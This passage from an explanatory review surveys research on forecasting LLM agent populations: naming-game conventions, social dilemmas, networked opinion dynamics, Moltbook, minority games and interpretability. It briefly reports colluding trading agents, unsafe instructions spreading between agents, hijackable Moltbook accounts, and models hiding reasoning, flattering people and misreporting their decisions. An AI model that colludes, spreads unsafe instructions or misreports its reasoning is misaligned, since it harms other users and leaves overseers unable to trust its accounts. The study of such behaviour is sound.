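Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how many agents it takes to change an established convention. They started with a group in which every agent remembered only successful matches on one letter, then made some agents always play the other letter. When this committed minority was large enough, everyone else switched to its letter. A smaller minority left the group with a mixture of the two.

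| Model | Groups that chose M over Q | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | none |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a group's convention depends on the model and on which convention they are trying to replace, so no single threshold applies to LLM groups in general. The share ranges from 2% to 67%, whereas experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25%. Llama 3.1 groups that started out agreeing on Q abandoned it for M without any committed agents.

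The exact numbers are uncertain because they come from ten runs for each case, or three for Llama 3. For most models, a minority counted as large enough only if the group switched within 30 rounds, so a smaller one might have succeeded given more time. *Indirect tipping* (2026) found that the threshold also depends on group size and can vary substantially from run to run in small groups. In large groups it is stable, and a model based on Flint and colleagues' equations predicts it accurately. Tests of one agent can therefore also predict the threshold in a large group, as long as they cover the agent's responses to its possible memories.

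### Had the models already seen the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the agents were reproducing conventions from their training data. Research on coordination games is widely published, and LLMs shown the prompt recognised it as a coordination game. When asked for the best move after a success, a model answered that players should repeat the same choice, and it predicted that they would quickly agree on one.

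In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) point out that the model was describing a game between two players. They asked several models whether they were facing one opponent or a population, and every answer was one opponent. If each pair kept the first letter that worked, different pairs would keep different letters and the group would not agree. They also argue that a committed minority would not make agents following a memorised script give up an established convention.

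Suppose every agent always kept its letter after a match and took its partner's letter after a mismatch. Two agents that disagreed would swap letters, so the number of agents using each letter would never change and the group would never reach agreement. The Llama 3.1 agents follow this rule closely in their second choice. Their consensus must therefore come from their departures from the rule, which a model's short description of good play leaves out.

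Flint Ashery and colleagues repeated the experiment with random six-character strings, chosen so that a single agent had no initial preference, and groups of Llama 3 agents still favoured one string over the other. They also found biased agreement after rewriting the prompt as a story or as bullet points. These checks make it unlikely that the models had memorised which option should win, but a general habit of coordinating could still come from training data. Agents that recognise a textbook game may also behave differently in a situation they don't recognise.

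### Strategies written out in advance

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini) to describe strategies in plain language and then turn each one into a computer program. The programs played the game without further help from the models, so anyone could read and test each strategy before the run, whereas researchers had to infer the naming-game agents' strategies from thousands of tests. For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies under instructions to favour the group ("Collective") and 512 under instructions to favour itself ("Selfish").

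The three games are social dilemmas, in which choices that benefit one player leave the group worse off. Each lasts 20 rounds, and players see only how many others cooperated, not who did. In the public goods game, each player keeps one unit or contributes it to a pot that is doubled and shared equally. In the collective risk game, everyone receives two units if at least half the players give up one unit. In the common pool game, players harvest a stock that regrows, taking either a modest share or twice as much. If everyone takes the double share when the stock is full, the stock is used up and never recovers.

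Willis and colleagues ran groups of 4 to 256 strategies, mixing Collective and Selfish ones in different proportions. They scored each outcome from 0%, the lowest total payoff possible in the game, to 100%, the highest. Groups generally did worse as the Selfish share grew, but the models differed greatly. In the public goods game, groups made up entirely of Gemini's Selfish strategies still did well, while groups with a majority of GPT's Selfish strategies scored close to 0%.

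Summarising how each strategy behaved on its own would not have revealed this difference. The researchers tested every program against all 5,461 possible histories of what the other players might do in a seven-round game with four players. Averaged over those histories, the Selfish strategies in the public goods game cooperated 8% of the time for Claude, 9% for GPT and 14% for Gemini. Gemini's strategies cooperated far more than the others in every round except the last, when they cooperated slightly less, and three-quarters of the histories lead up to that last round. This pattern is visible when the single-strategy results are split by round, but not in the overall average.

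Tests in small groups could also mislead. Gemini's strategies for the common pool game did well in groups of four, whatever the mixture, but in groups of 64 even an all-Collective group scored only about 50%. Someone could have looked for this weakness by reading the programs or feeding them the history of a larger game, but it was easier to run the larger game, which takes little compute once the strategies are programs.

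Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users who sometimes copied the model and attitude of a user with a higher payoff. After 2,000 generations, the results depended heavily on how many agents played together.

| Game | Score, groups of 4 | Score, groups of 64 | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% | 40% | 11% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% | 18% | 9% |
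| Common pool | 91% | 15% | 56% | 19% |

Part of this pattern follows from the payoffs and would apply to any players. In the public goods game, a contributor in a group of four gets back 0.5 of each unit it contributes, but in a group of 64 it gets back only about 0.03. Small groups also sometimes consist entirely of Collective strategies, which then earn high payoffs, so other users copy them. If half of all users are Collective, about one in 16 groups of four is entirely Collective, but practically no groups of 64 are. Someone could therefore have predicted the direction of the effect from the rules of the game, but finding the exact scores and which model's strategies would spread required running the simulation.

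The wording of the instructions also affected the strategies. The prompts used four near-synonyms for each attitude, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial". In the common pool game, strategies written for the word "collective" were on average closer to the Selfish strategies than to those written for its synonyms. The simulation was also very simple. Agents had two possible actions and couldn't communicate, and users cared only about payoffs. The scores depended on how strongly payoffs influenced copying, although larger groups remained at greater risk of poor outcomes.

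### Opinions in a network

In the naming game any two agents could meet, but people and online accounts mostly interact with a limited set of contacts. In *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026) placed 100 agents in networks with different levels of homophily, the tendency to be linked to others with the same opinion. The agents debated whether a ship remains the same ship after all its parts are replaced. Each started by strongly agreeing or strongly disagreeing that it does. After hearing a neighbour's argument, an agent could accept it and move one step towards the neighbour on a seven-point scale, reject it and move one step away, or ignore it.

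When equal numbers started on each side, groups of Llama 3.2 agents drifted towards the agreeing side in every network except the one with the largest share of links inside each camp. When only 10 of the 100 agents started out agreeing, the group still moved mostly to their side if links ran mainly between the two camps. With more links inside each camp, it stayed mostly on the disagreeing side. Groups of Gemma 3 agents, by contrast, hardly changed in any network.

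Testing agents in pairs would have predicted that Gemma's population wouldn't move, because its agents almost never changed their minds after a conversation. Pair tests would have been less useful for Llama. Cau and colleagues sorted opinions into low and high and measured how often an agent moved towards a partner from the other side. With equal camps, the rates were high in both directions, which doesn't explain why the population drifted towards agreement. Measuring movement across all seven points on the opinion scale might.

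Gemma groups also began to move when agents were told how opinions were distributed among their neighbours. A Gemma agent with a low opinion then almost always moved towards a partner with a high one if most of its neighbours were on the partner's side. A test of two agents would have missed this effect unless it gave them the same information about neighbours. The researchers measured how often agents moved during the group runs, but did not check whether those rates were enough to reproduce the group's behaviour.

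These results come from very small models, with about three and four billion parameters, and from a single philosophical question, with only one network for each level of homophily. In earlier work, the researchers found that the effect of rewording the claim to say that the ship is different depended heavily on the model. Larger models may behave differently, but the majority also influences agents in other setups. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) found that one simple formula from statistical physics describes this influence in groups of 20 to 500 agents.

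### Agents outside the laboratory

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum designed mainly for AI agents, is the largest public example of LLM agents interacting with one another. By 2 February 2026, the site had reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). Its early posts included discussions of "Crustafarianism", a mock religion concerned with memory and identity. Observers could easily take this for a culture the agents had developed themselves.

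*Let There Be Claws* notes that public posts on Moltbook alone can't separate human prompting from the agents' own behaviour, and that the site did little or nothing to verify whether an agent or a person was operating an account. A person could tell an agent what to post, or write its general instructions and leave the rest to the model. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) cites a report that an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site.

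The overall shape of a network of agents doesn't establish whether groups do anything a single agent does not. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) examined the first three and a half days of activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A small share of accounts produced much of the activity, and the average pair of accounts was connected by a chain of about three links. Human social networks and many other kinds of network have similar features, so someone could have predicted them without testing any agents. Many posts were also duplicates, and a few viral templates may account for some of the apparent patterns in what agents wrote.

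To find out whether Moltbook's discussions were a group effect, researchers would need to know what instructions each agent had received and compare its posts with what it writes alone.

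## Can the whole be predicted if only its broad features matter?

Even when a process is irreducible in its details, some summary of it can be easy to work out in advance. Most forecasters want a summary rather than the details. A regulator worried about a crash, for example, wants to know roughly how far prices might fall and has little use for the exact order of a million trades. In the routing game, the long-run average was exactly predictable even when the daily traffic was chaotic. If most populations of AI systems are like this, irreducibility is not much of a practical limit.

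### Simplify first or run first

Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, searched for such summaries in Wolfram's 256 elementary cellular automata. They used a form of coarse-graining that divides the row into blocks of *N* cells and replaces each block with one new cell. A fixed table gives the new cell's colour for every possible block. Different blocks can get the same colour, so this step loses information.

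The method then compares two routes. The first runs the original rule for *N* steps and simplifies the result. The second simplifies the starting row and runs a new rule for one step. If both routes end at the same row for every starting row, the new rule is an exact summary of the old one. Only a block and its two neighbours can affect what the block becomes in *N* steps, so a computer can check this by trying every row of 3*N* cells.

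Rule 146, whose patterns look random, passes this test with blocks of three. Under Rule 146, a cell becomes black if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. Otherwise it becomes white. The table makes a new cell black only if all three cells in its block are black.

Suppose three cells in a row are black after a step. The middle one must have been black before the step. If it had been white, it would have turned black only if exactly one of its neighbours was black, but that neighbour would then have turned white, as any black cell next to a white one does. For the middle cell to stay black, both its neighbours must have been black, and they could stay black only if the next cells out were black too. So three black cells in a row always come from five. By the same reasoning, five come from seven and seven from nine.

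After three steps, a block is solid black only if it and the blocks on both sides were solid black at the start. This is Rule 128, under which a cell is black only if it and both its neighbours were black. Rule 128 has a shortcut, because a cell is black at step *t* only if the 2*t* + 1 cells centred on it were all black at the start. Whether a block will be solid black after 3,000 steps of Rule 146 therefore depends only on the 2,001 blocks centred on it in the starting row.

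The forecast is exact but usually uninformative. In a random starting row, one block in eight is solid black. After three steps the proportion is one in 512, and after six steps it is one in 32,768. From then on, Rule 128 correctly forecasts that almost no blocks will be solid black, but it omits the small-scale pattern, which continues.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found some coarse-graining for 240 of the 256 elementary rules. The 16 failures were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents when left is swapped with right, black with white, or both. They did not know whether they failed because their blocks were too small or for a more fundamental reason. When one elementary rule summarised another, it was never more complex than the rule it summarised.

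Israeli and Goldenfeld include Rule 110, which is universal, in their list of successes, but they acknowledge that the result is trivial. They replaced each block of five cells with one new cell, which was black only if the block read white, black, white, black, white. Rule 110 can't produce that pattern, so the pattern can appear only in the starting row. After the first step every new cell is white, as under Rule 0. This forecast is correct whatever program the row is running, so it doesn't help find the program's output. They also count Rule 110 as irreducible just because it is universal, which is a looser standard than Zwirn and Delahaye's.

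The method can discard two kinds of detail. Some differences between blocks have no effect on later rows. Others do affect later rows, and the method can discard them only because the table hides their effects. In Rule 146, for example, moving one isolated black cell can change the small-scale pattern far away without ever creating a solid block. Discarding only the first kind leaves the summary as complex as the original. A simpler summary must also discard the second kind, so its usefulness depends on whether anyone needs those details.

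A later paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (Israeli and Goldenfeld, 2006), argues that nearly every automaton has a coarse-graining if the blocks are large enough. But this only guarantees that some feature is predictable, and the forecaster can't choose which one. Physicists have been luckier, because some of the features they can predict are ones that people want to know. *Prediction* (Sornette and Osorio, 2010) gives the example of the air in an office. After a few collisions nobody can predict the path of any of its roughly 10²⁵ molecules, yet one short formula gives the pressure from the volume, the temperature and the amount of gas.

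### How exact must a forecast be?

Tabatabaei Ghomi argues more generally that irreducibility rules out only forecasts that cover every possible case, reach indefinitely far ahead or are perfectly precise, and that no science makes such forecasts. Computer scientists find good approximate answers to many problems that are too hard to solve exactly, such as seating wedding guests so that friends share a table.

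He illustrates the point with the Brier score, which meteorologists use to grade forecasts. It is calculated by squaring the gap between each outcome's forecast probability and what happened (1 if it occurred, 0 if not), adding up the squares for each day, and averaging the daily totals. With two outcomes, such as rain or no rain, a perfect forecaster scores 0 and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 2. A forecaster who is right six days out of ten scores 0.48 if she claims 60% confidence and 0.66 if she claims 90%. Giving both outcomes 50% every day scores 0.50, so her 60% forecasts are better than nothing, though far from perfect, and her 90% forecasts are worse than nothing.

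Tabatabaei Ghomi criticizes computational emergence, the family of views that includes Bedau's weak emergence. If its defenders require perfect prediction, every natural process counts as emergent, but if they accept ordinary scientific standards, an irreducible process may still be predictable.

Defenders had already refined the view. In 2008 Bedau specified that only an accurate and complete derivation requires simulation, which Tabatabaei Ghomi considers a retreat to perfect standards. Philippe Huneman added that an emergent system should also show stable large-scale regularities. Tabatabaei Ghomi likes grading emergence by how much coarse-graining a system needs before it becomes predictable, but thinks that irreducibility then contributes nothing. Paul Hovda proposed measuring emergence by the amount of computation a derivation takes, and conceded that this amount depends on the formal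 language and on how one counts steps.

Defining emergence by the failure of exact prediction doesn't make everything emergent, because irreducibility is a property of rules and not every rule has it. Rule 90 can be forecast exactly, while nobody knows a shortcut for Rule 110. This argument suits software especially well, because a pricing program is itself a rule, not an approximate description of one. But the argument defends only the concept of emergence, and a forecaster who needs a rough figure still has no reason to give up.

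Tabatabaei Ghomi's argument removes an obstacle to rough forecasts but doesn't show that good ones exist. He claims that irreducibility, however one defines it, disappears under coarse-graining, and his example is the trivial step from Rule 110 to Rule 0. Some calculations seem to resist even rough forecasts. Cryptographers, for example, square a number, keep the remainder after dividing by a large fixed number, and repeat this millions of times. Without the factors of the fixed number, nobody knows how to do much better than a coin toss at guessing whether the result will be odd or even, except by doing the squarings in order. Cryptographers chose this calculation because it scrambles its input so well. Most populations of agents aren't designed to do that, and several models suggest that they can behave more like the gas.

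### The minority game

The minority game is a simplified stock market in which *N* agents repeatedly choose one of two sides, and those on the less popular side win. Each agent sees which side won each of the last *m* rounds, so there are 2ᵐ possible histories. Each agent has a few strategies, which are random tables that assign a side to every history. It scores each strategy by how often it would have won, and plays the one with the highest score. The agents are simple, but each agent's scores depend on the past choices of all the others.

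The quantity of interest is the imbalance between the two sides. If *N* agents chose sides by tossing coins, the average squared imbalance would be *N*, so with 100 agents one side would typically lead by about ten. *Minority Games* (2008) reports that in the game, the average squared imbalance per agent depends only on the ratio α = 2ᵐ/*N*, where *m* is the number of rounds each agent remembers. It is therefore the same for 100 agents who remember five rounds as for 200 who remember six.

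As α falls from a high value, the imbalance drops below the coin-tossing level, reaches a minimum, and then rises well above that level. At values of α lower than the one at the minimum, many agents respond to the same history in the same way, so the typical imbalance grows in proportion to *N*, rather than to the square root of *N* as it does at higher values. The minimum marks a phase transition, a sharp change in the behaviour of the whole at a particular value of a setting.

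*Exact solution of a modified El Farol's bar problem* uses the mathematics of disordered materials to locate this transition without needing a simulation. If each agent has *S* strategies, the transition occurs at a ratio of about *S*/2 − 0.6626. With two strategies each, the critical ratio is 0.337, so agents who remember five rounds reach it at a population of about 95.

The transition also changes whether the history helps an observer predict the next winner. Some histories favour one side in the next round when the ratio is above the critical value, but none do when it is below. *Minority games, evolving capitals and replicator dynamics* (2009) explains this in a variant of the game with a counting argument. The next winner is unpredictable only if the agents' choices balance out after every history, which gives one condition per history. The population can satisfy all these conditions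 only if it contains enough agents whose behaviour can adjust.

The theory works best above the critical ratio, where the game ends up in the same statistical state however it starts. Below it, *The Minority Game*, an introductory guide, describes a region where the size of the fluctuations depends strongly on the strategies' starting scores. The solution can still be used to locate the start of this region, because its predicted response to small disturbances becomes infinite at the transition.

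### Agreement governed by one number

Groups of LLM agents can follow similar laws. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave agents a choice between two meaningless labels and started half the group on each. At every step, a program picked one agent at random, showed it everyone else's current label, and asked which label it would support. The agents had no memory and no instruction to agree.

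Let *m* now be the share of agents using the first label minus the share using the second. The probability that an agent picks the first label was close to

½ [1 + tanh(β*m*)],

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. With a 60–40 split, *m* is 0.2. An agent with β = 2 then joins the majority 69% of the time, so the majority tends to grow. An agent with β = 0.5 joins it only 55% of the time, so the majority tends to shrink. The dividing line is β = 1, because near an even split tanh(β*m*) is almost equal to β*m*.

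Complete agreement requires a stronger force. Even when everybody else agrees, an agent picks the other label with a probability of about e^(−2β). A group of *N* agents therefore has about *N* × e^(−2β) dissenters at any time. That number is less than one only if β is greater than half the natural logarithm of *N*, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. De Marzo and colleagues derive the same threshold from the size of random fluctuations. The time to reach agreement grows only with the logarithm of *N* above the threshold but exponentially with *N* below it, so in practice large groups below the threshold never agree.

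For most of the models tested, β fell as the group grew, which gave each model a critical group size. This size was about 30 for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still above the threshold in groups of 1,000, the largest tested. The formula fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against a small majority.

Since the agents have no memory, one could measure β without running a group, by showing a single agent invented lists with majorities of different sizes. But the theory doesn't predict how β changes with group size, and that relationship may not hold for other models. The supplement to *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, by a partly overlapping team, reports a majority force that stays stable or rises in larger groups. The one-number law also depends on neutral labels. When the labels were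 "yes" and "no", the agents preferred "yes" strongly enough to change the shape of the curve.

### Forecasting groups that argue

Agents in most applications exchange reasons as well as labels. El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, tested whether a physics-style rule could still predict how such agents behave, using about 10,000 groups. Most groups consisted of 32 agents running the same small model, chosen from four. Each group spent eight rounds discussing either a mathematics problem with two possible answers or a political statement, such as one calling mandatory vaccination a violation of bodily autonomy. Each agent had its own persona or area of expertise. A fixed network determined which agents exchanged messages and marked each link as friendly or unfriendly.

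The rule comes from the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet line up. Each opinion is +1 or −1. An agent's next opinion is +1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*h*)), where

*h* = *a* × (sum of friendly contacts' opinions) + *b* × (sum of unfriendly contacts' opinions) + *g*.

Here *g* is the agent's own leaning, which El and colleagues estimated from the text of its persona and the question. They write an equivalent rule using three "couplings" in place of *a* and *b*, one for having any link and one for each kind of link. They fitted the weights to observed changes from one round to the next. The friendly weight *a* ranged from 0.99 to 3.03. The unfriendly weight *b* never exceeded 0.73 and was clearly negative in only one case, so agents mostly ignored or mildly followed contacts labelled unfriendly.

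Agents rarely change opinion, so a forecast of no change is right most of the time. To correct for this, El and colleagues averaged accuracy over four cases, defined by whether the agent's opinion changed and which opinion it ended up with. Always forecasting no change for the next round then scores 50%. They compared the rule with three baselines. One keeps every opinion fixed, one uses only the agents' own leanings, and the "mean-field" one replaces the network with the group's average opinion.

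The table gives the accuracy on new questions and new random networks. A "whole run" forecast starts from the initial opinions and gets no corrections along the way.

| Agents and topic | Fitted rule, next round | Fitted rule, whole run | Best baseline, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, politics | 86.3% | 77.2% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 3n, politics | 75.1% | 66.8% | 65.8% |
| Qwen 3.5, politics | 78.8% | 69.2% | 65.5% |
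| Llama 3.1, politics | 80.8% | 69.5% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, mathematics | 85.0% | 65.9% | 55.5% |
| Gemma 3n, mathematics | 80.8% | 68.4% | 68.3% |
| Qwen 3.5, mathematics | 85.2% | 64.2% | 61.1% |
| Llama 3.1, mathematics | 76.4% | 60.8% | 60.5% |

The rule forecasts the next round well, but its advantage sometimes disappears over a whole run. For Gemma and Llama agents discussing mathematics, knowing the network added almost nothing to knowing the average opinion. GPT-4o-mini was the only model tested on other families of networks, where the rule's whole-run accuracy ranged from 59.7% to 89.3%. In groups of 64 agents, half running GPT-5.6 Sol and half DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whole-run accuracy was 70.4% for politics and 67.4% for mathematics, so the approach isn't limited to small models.

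Forecasts of the mix of outcomes across many groups were better. El and colleagues sorted groups into five types, such as those that kept their initial majority and those that reversed it. Simulations with the fitted rule reproduced the share of each type to within about three percentage points on average for mathematics and five for politics. The simulations could not reliably predict a particular group's type, partly because when El and colleagues ran a group four times with the same personas, network and question, the runs often ended differently. Those differences come from randomness in the models' word selection, not from irreducibility.

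The fitted rule also explains why groups became more decided as they talked. El and colleagues added an adjustable amount of randomness to the rule and looked for the level at which a group switches between staying undecided and forming firm opinions. The randomness in the actual groups was below that level for every model and topic, so their initial indecision was unstable and they moved towards consensus or split into two firm camps.

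Predicting groups this way still requires running agents, because fitting the rule took data from thousands of group discussions. Once fitted, the rule can forecast new groups with almost no computation. The groups were also much simpler than most deployed systems. They answered one yes-or-no question at a time, their networks never changed, and agents saw only the latest messages. The rule ignores the content of the messages. It is unknown how well such a rule would predict groups of agents that remember earlier discussions, choose their own contacts or take actions with lasting effects.

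### Near a tipping point

A simple law can predict that a group has two possible outcomes without predicting which one will occur. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment* adds the model's bias, *h*, to the formula for agreement, which becomes ½ [1 + tanh(β(*m* + *h*))]. If β is large and the bias is small, the group can settle on the option its members prefer or remain stuck on the other.

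The experiments confirmed this. Groups of 50 Gemma 3 agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". From an even start, they always settled on self-identification. When 90% started on biological sex classification, virtually every group stayed there. When 70% did, small random differences decided the result, and some groups went one way and some the other. The formula correctly predicted which pairs of options would have two stable outcomes and, on average, how many stubborn agents it would take to tip a group.

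Small errors in the forecasting rule also matter more when the system amplifies them. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) gives a general bound on the total error. It is at most five times the one-step error if the system shrinks errors by a fifth at every step, but it can reach nearly 1,200 times the one-step error after thirty steps if the system enlarges them by a fifth. The leveraged fund near its threshold amplified errors in this way.

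Sornette and Osorio are more hopeful about predicting extreme events. They argue that some of the largest crashes and earthquakes arise from feedback loops that switch on temporarily and leave recognisable traces as they build up. They present this as a hypothesis, and the Binance liquidation data give it little support so far. In those data, neither borrowing nor market conditions beforehand predicted how severe a crash would be.

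### When the missing detail matters

A summary fails if two situations it treats as identical lead to different results. The stop orders were an example, because a tiny change in their level decided whether the falling price triggered them.

Predicting from averages is especially risky when agents see different things and respond abruptly. Suppose each trader sells if it estimates the market's loss at more than 10%. If the estimates are spread evenly between 4% and 12%, the average is 8%, so a prediction based on the average would be that every trader holds. But a quarter of them sell. Adding more traders doesn't help, because the error comes from averaging the estimates before applying the rule.

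Itkin predicts when a model that needs little compute can replace a population of LLM agents, using Israeli and Goldenfeld's condition that simplifying the system and then running it should give the same result as running it and then simplifying. If all agents respond to one public number, such as an inflation rate, the error from using an average agent shrinks with the square root of the population. If each agent has its own slightly wrong reading of that number, the error stops shrinking once the population reaches a size that depends on how curved the response is. That size was about 25,000 agents for simulated households' decisions about how much to spend, where the response was nearly a straight line, and about 29 for their decisions about whether to work.

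Itkin, an independent researcher, calls the wider scheme a heuristic, not a theorem. The tests also used simple agents fitted to LLM answers (mostly DeepSeek's) rather than full LLM societies. They still suggest that it is useful to check what each agent sees before trusting an average.

### Changing the agents or telling them the forecast

Updating the model behind a population of AI agents can change the numbers in a simple law or the kind of behaviour that the law predicts. The gas formula doesn't have this problem because molecules don't change. When the researchers replaced Gemma 3 with Llama 3.1 8B in the experiment on gender and sex classification, the second stable outcome disappeared. In De Marzo and colleagues' tests, critical group sizes differed more than thirtyfold between models released within about a year of one another. Sornette and Osorio make the same point about statistical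 forecasting in general, saying that formulas fitted to past data stay close to optimal only while the process stays the same. An operator can measure the new numbers, often with little effort, but only after learning that the model has changed. That may be hard in a market, where the agents usually belong to other firms.

Agents can also undo a forecast by using it. *Impact of meta-order in the Minority Game* (2011) defines the game's predictability as the squared average imbalance after each history, averaged over all histories, and notes that the agents' learning minimizes it. If one side tends to win after a certain history, strategies that choose that side gain points and more agents use them, which reduces the advantage. Announcing a forecast would have the same effect much faster. If everyone believed side A would be the smaller side next round, they would all choose it and make it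 the larger.

In other games, a forecast can come true because the players believe it. When the economy was neither strong nor weak, each fund investor did best by doing what most of the others did, so an investor who believed a forecast of a run would redeem, and one who believed a forecast of calm would stay. Either forecast would be right if everyone believed it, so even a forecaster who knew everything about the fund would be choosing the outcome by announcing it. But in the minority game, a forecaster can announce the expected size of the imbalance without making the forecast wrong, because knowing the size doesn't help anyone choose a side.

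## How far does explaining each agent explain the system?

A formula fitted to past discussions can forecast a group's opinions without explaining what happens inside an agent. Interpretability research instead tries to find the computation inside a model that produces its behaviour. Reading the code is enough for a bookseller's pricing program, but a large language model is much harder, partly because a single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers can now split a model's internal activity into features that each track one concept, and how they have traced small circuits, such as one that detects repeated patterns. If this research succeeded completely, it would give a rule for each agent, like the eight-entry table for a cell of Rule 110. Researchers disagree about how much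 such a rule would reveal about what the agent does among other agents.

### The argument from irreducibility

Some critics of interpretability expect explanations of individual agents to predict little in new conditions. They argue that an agent's behaviour depends on its surroundings, which the agent also changes, so a forecaster has to treat the two as one system. Similarly, an ecologist can't forecast how a species will fare without considering its predators, its prey and the habitat they all alter. The critics think such systems are probably computationally irreducible, meaning there is no quicker way to find out what an agent will do than to run it in exactly the environment it will face. They argue that even this is impossible in new conditions, because nobody can specify the environment in advance. They conclude that safety plans should rely on coarse models and simple restrictions,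 such as limiting which actions an agent can take.

Critics compare detailed interpretability to the Human Brain Project, an expensive attempt to simulate a brain from the bottom up that fell far short of its aim. But researchers with full access to a neural network can read every number in it, change any of them and rerun it as often as they like, whereas neuroscientists can record only a small part of a living brain at once.

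The claim of irreducibility is the weakest step. It rests on a resemblance between AI systems and ecosystems, and nobody has proved it for an AI agent in a realistic environment. Even if it were true, it would only rule out a general shortcut for predicting the exact outcome, and someone who wants to know whether a model will lie about its test results doesn't need to predict every word it writes.

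### What people select for

A common reply is that trained and engineered systems are mostly reducible, because people choose systems that behave regularly. A computer can run programs whose output nobody can forecast, but companies buy payroll software that calculates the same pay for the same hours. Training likewise adjusts a model until it performs reliably on its training tasks.

This is persuasive for a single system in conditions like those it was tested in. It is much weaker for a population, because selection acts only on what somebody trains or tests. Before the 2010 crash, each trading firm could keep the programs that made it money, but nobody tested all the firms' programs together in a market short of buyers. Meta trained Llama 3.1 to be useful to people, not to agree on a letter with 23 copies of itself. Competition removes firms that lose money, but the survivors may still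 harm everyone else. The colluding speculators in Dou and colleagues' simulations, for example, were regular and profitable.

Some developers do test their agents together. A company that builds a team of agents for one job can run the whole team and discard arrangements that fail. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, propose dividing the team's performance by the best performance of a single agent with the same computing budget. Suppose a team solves 60% of its tasks. With the same budget, one agent could attempt each task several times and submit its most common answer. If the single agent solves 50%, the ratio is 1.2 and teamwork has helped. If it solves 66%, the ratio is 0.91 and one agent would have been a better use of the budget.

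Fan and colleagues would say a design choice produced a real gain from collaboration only if the ratio is above 1. This seems too strict for judging a single change, because a change that raised the ratio from 0.8 to 0.95 would fail the test even though it helped. A high ratio doesn't rule out rare failures, because it is an average over tasks. The measure can only be used where the agents share a task and someone can run the whole team, so it doesn't apply to most markets.

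### What the parts do and don't settle

A system can be irreducible even when each of its parts is reducible, as with the cells of Rule 110. The critics are wrong to infer from this that knowledge of the parts is useless.

Nobody knows a general shortcut for computing the later rows of Rule 110, but its table is enough to prove some facts about them. A cell whose right-hand neighbour is white always keeps its colour, and a white cell whose right-hand neighbour is black always turns black. If a finite pattern starts on an otherwise white row, its right edge therefore never moves and its left edge advances by one cell per step, so after a million steps the pattern is a million cells wider, whatever has happened inside it.

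The rules of AI agents can provide similar guarantees. If each of 100 trading agents can sell at most 50 contracts a minute, the group can sell at most 5,000 a minute, however complicated the trading becomes. This guarantee requires each agent's limit to hold in every situation, which is easy to check in a ten-line program but very hard to establish by examining a language model's internals.

Studying one component can also uncover a fault that doesn't depend on the group, such as the server at Knight Capital that never stopped sending orders. In the naming game, a record of how one agent responds to every possible memory was enough to predict which word a group would choose.

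Most explanation methods explain one output of one model. Two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the output. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests treating a signal from another agent as one of those parts. An analyst might then find that agent B sold mainly because of a warning from agent A. But A may have sent the warning because B had sold earlier, so the explanation of B's decision leads back to B's own earlier sale. Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Agentic Systems*, argue that techniques developed mainly for static models fall short when decisions build on one another in this way.

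### Reading and questioning the agents

LLM agents usually communicate in ordinary language, so people can read what passes between them. Najarro and colleagues argue that this makes groups of LLM agents unusually easy to inspect, even though each agent is complex. They list six sources of evidence. Four apply to any single model: its outputs, the influence of its inputs, the concepts it represents and its internal circuits. The other two, especially relevant to agents, are what an agent writes about its decisions or says when asked about them, and the traces it leaves in its surroundings, such as shared files and records of the tools it used.

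Researchers have tried to explain both individual agents and the interactions between them. Anand and colleagues extracted the fund investors' beliefs from their written reasoning. In a 2023 simulation of a town, researchers used the agents' memory records to trace how news spread. TerraLingua, a simulated world in which agents compete for resources and eventually die, includes an "AI Anthropologist" that reconstructs the society's history from logs and the objects agents leave behind. *Agents of Chaos*, a 2026 study of six agents with email, a chat service and editable memory files, documented unsafe instructions spreading from one agent to another.

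This approach needs complete logs, including each agent's private instructions, which outsiders don't have for a site like Moltbook. It also needs text that reflects what caused the behaviour. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) argues for having models explain themselves to people in conversation. But Najarro and colleagues cite evidence that models can hide their reasoning, tell people what they want to hear and give unreliable accounts of their decisions. They recommend checking self-reports against other evidence.

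Even honest agents may not know why their group acted as it did. Asking all 24 agents in the naming game why their group had settled on M would probably not have revealed the bias, because none of them had seen the group.

### Measuring coordination

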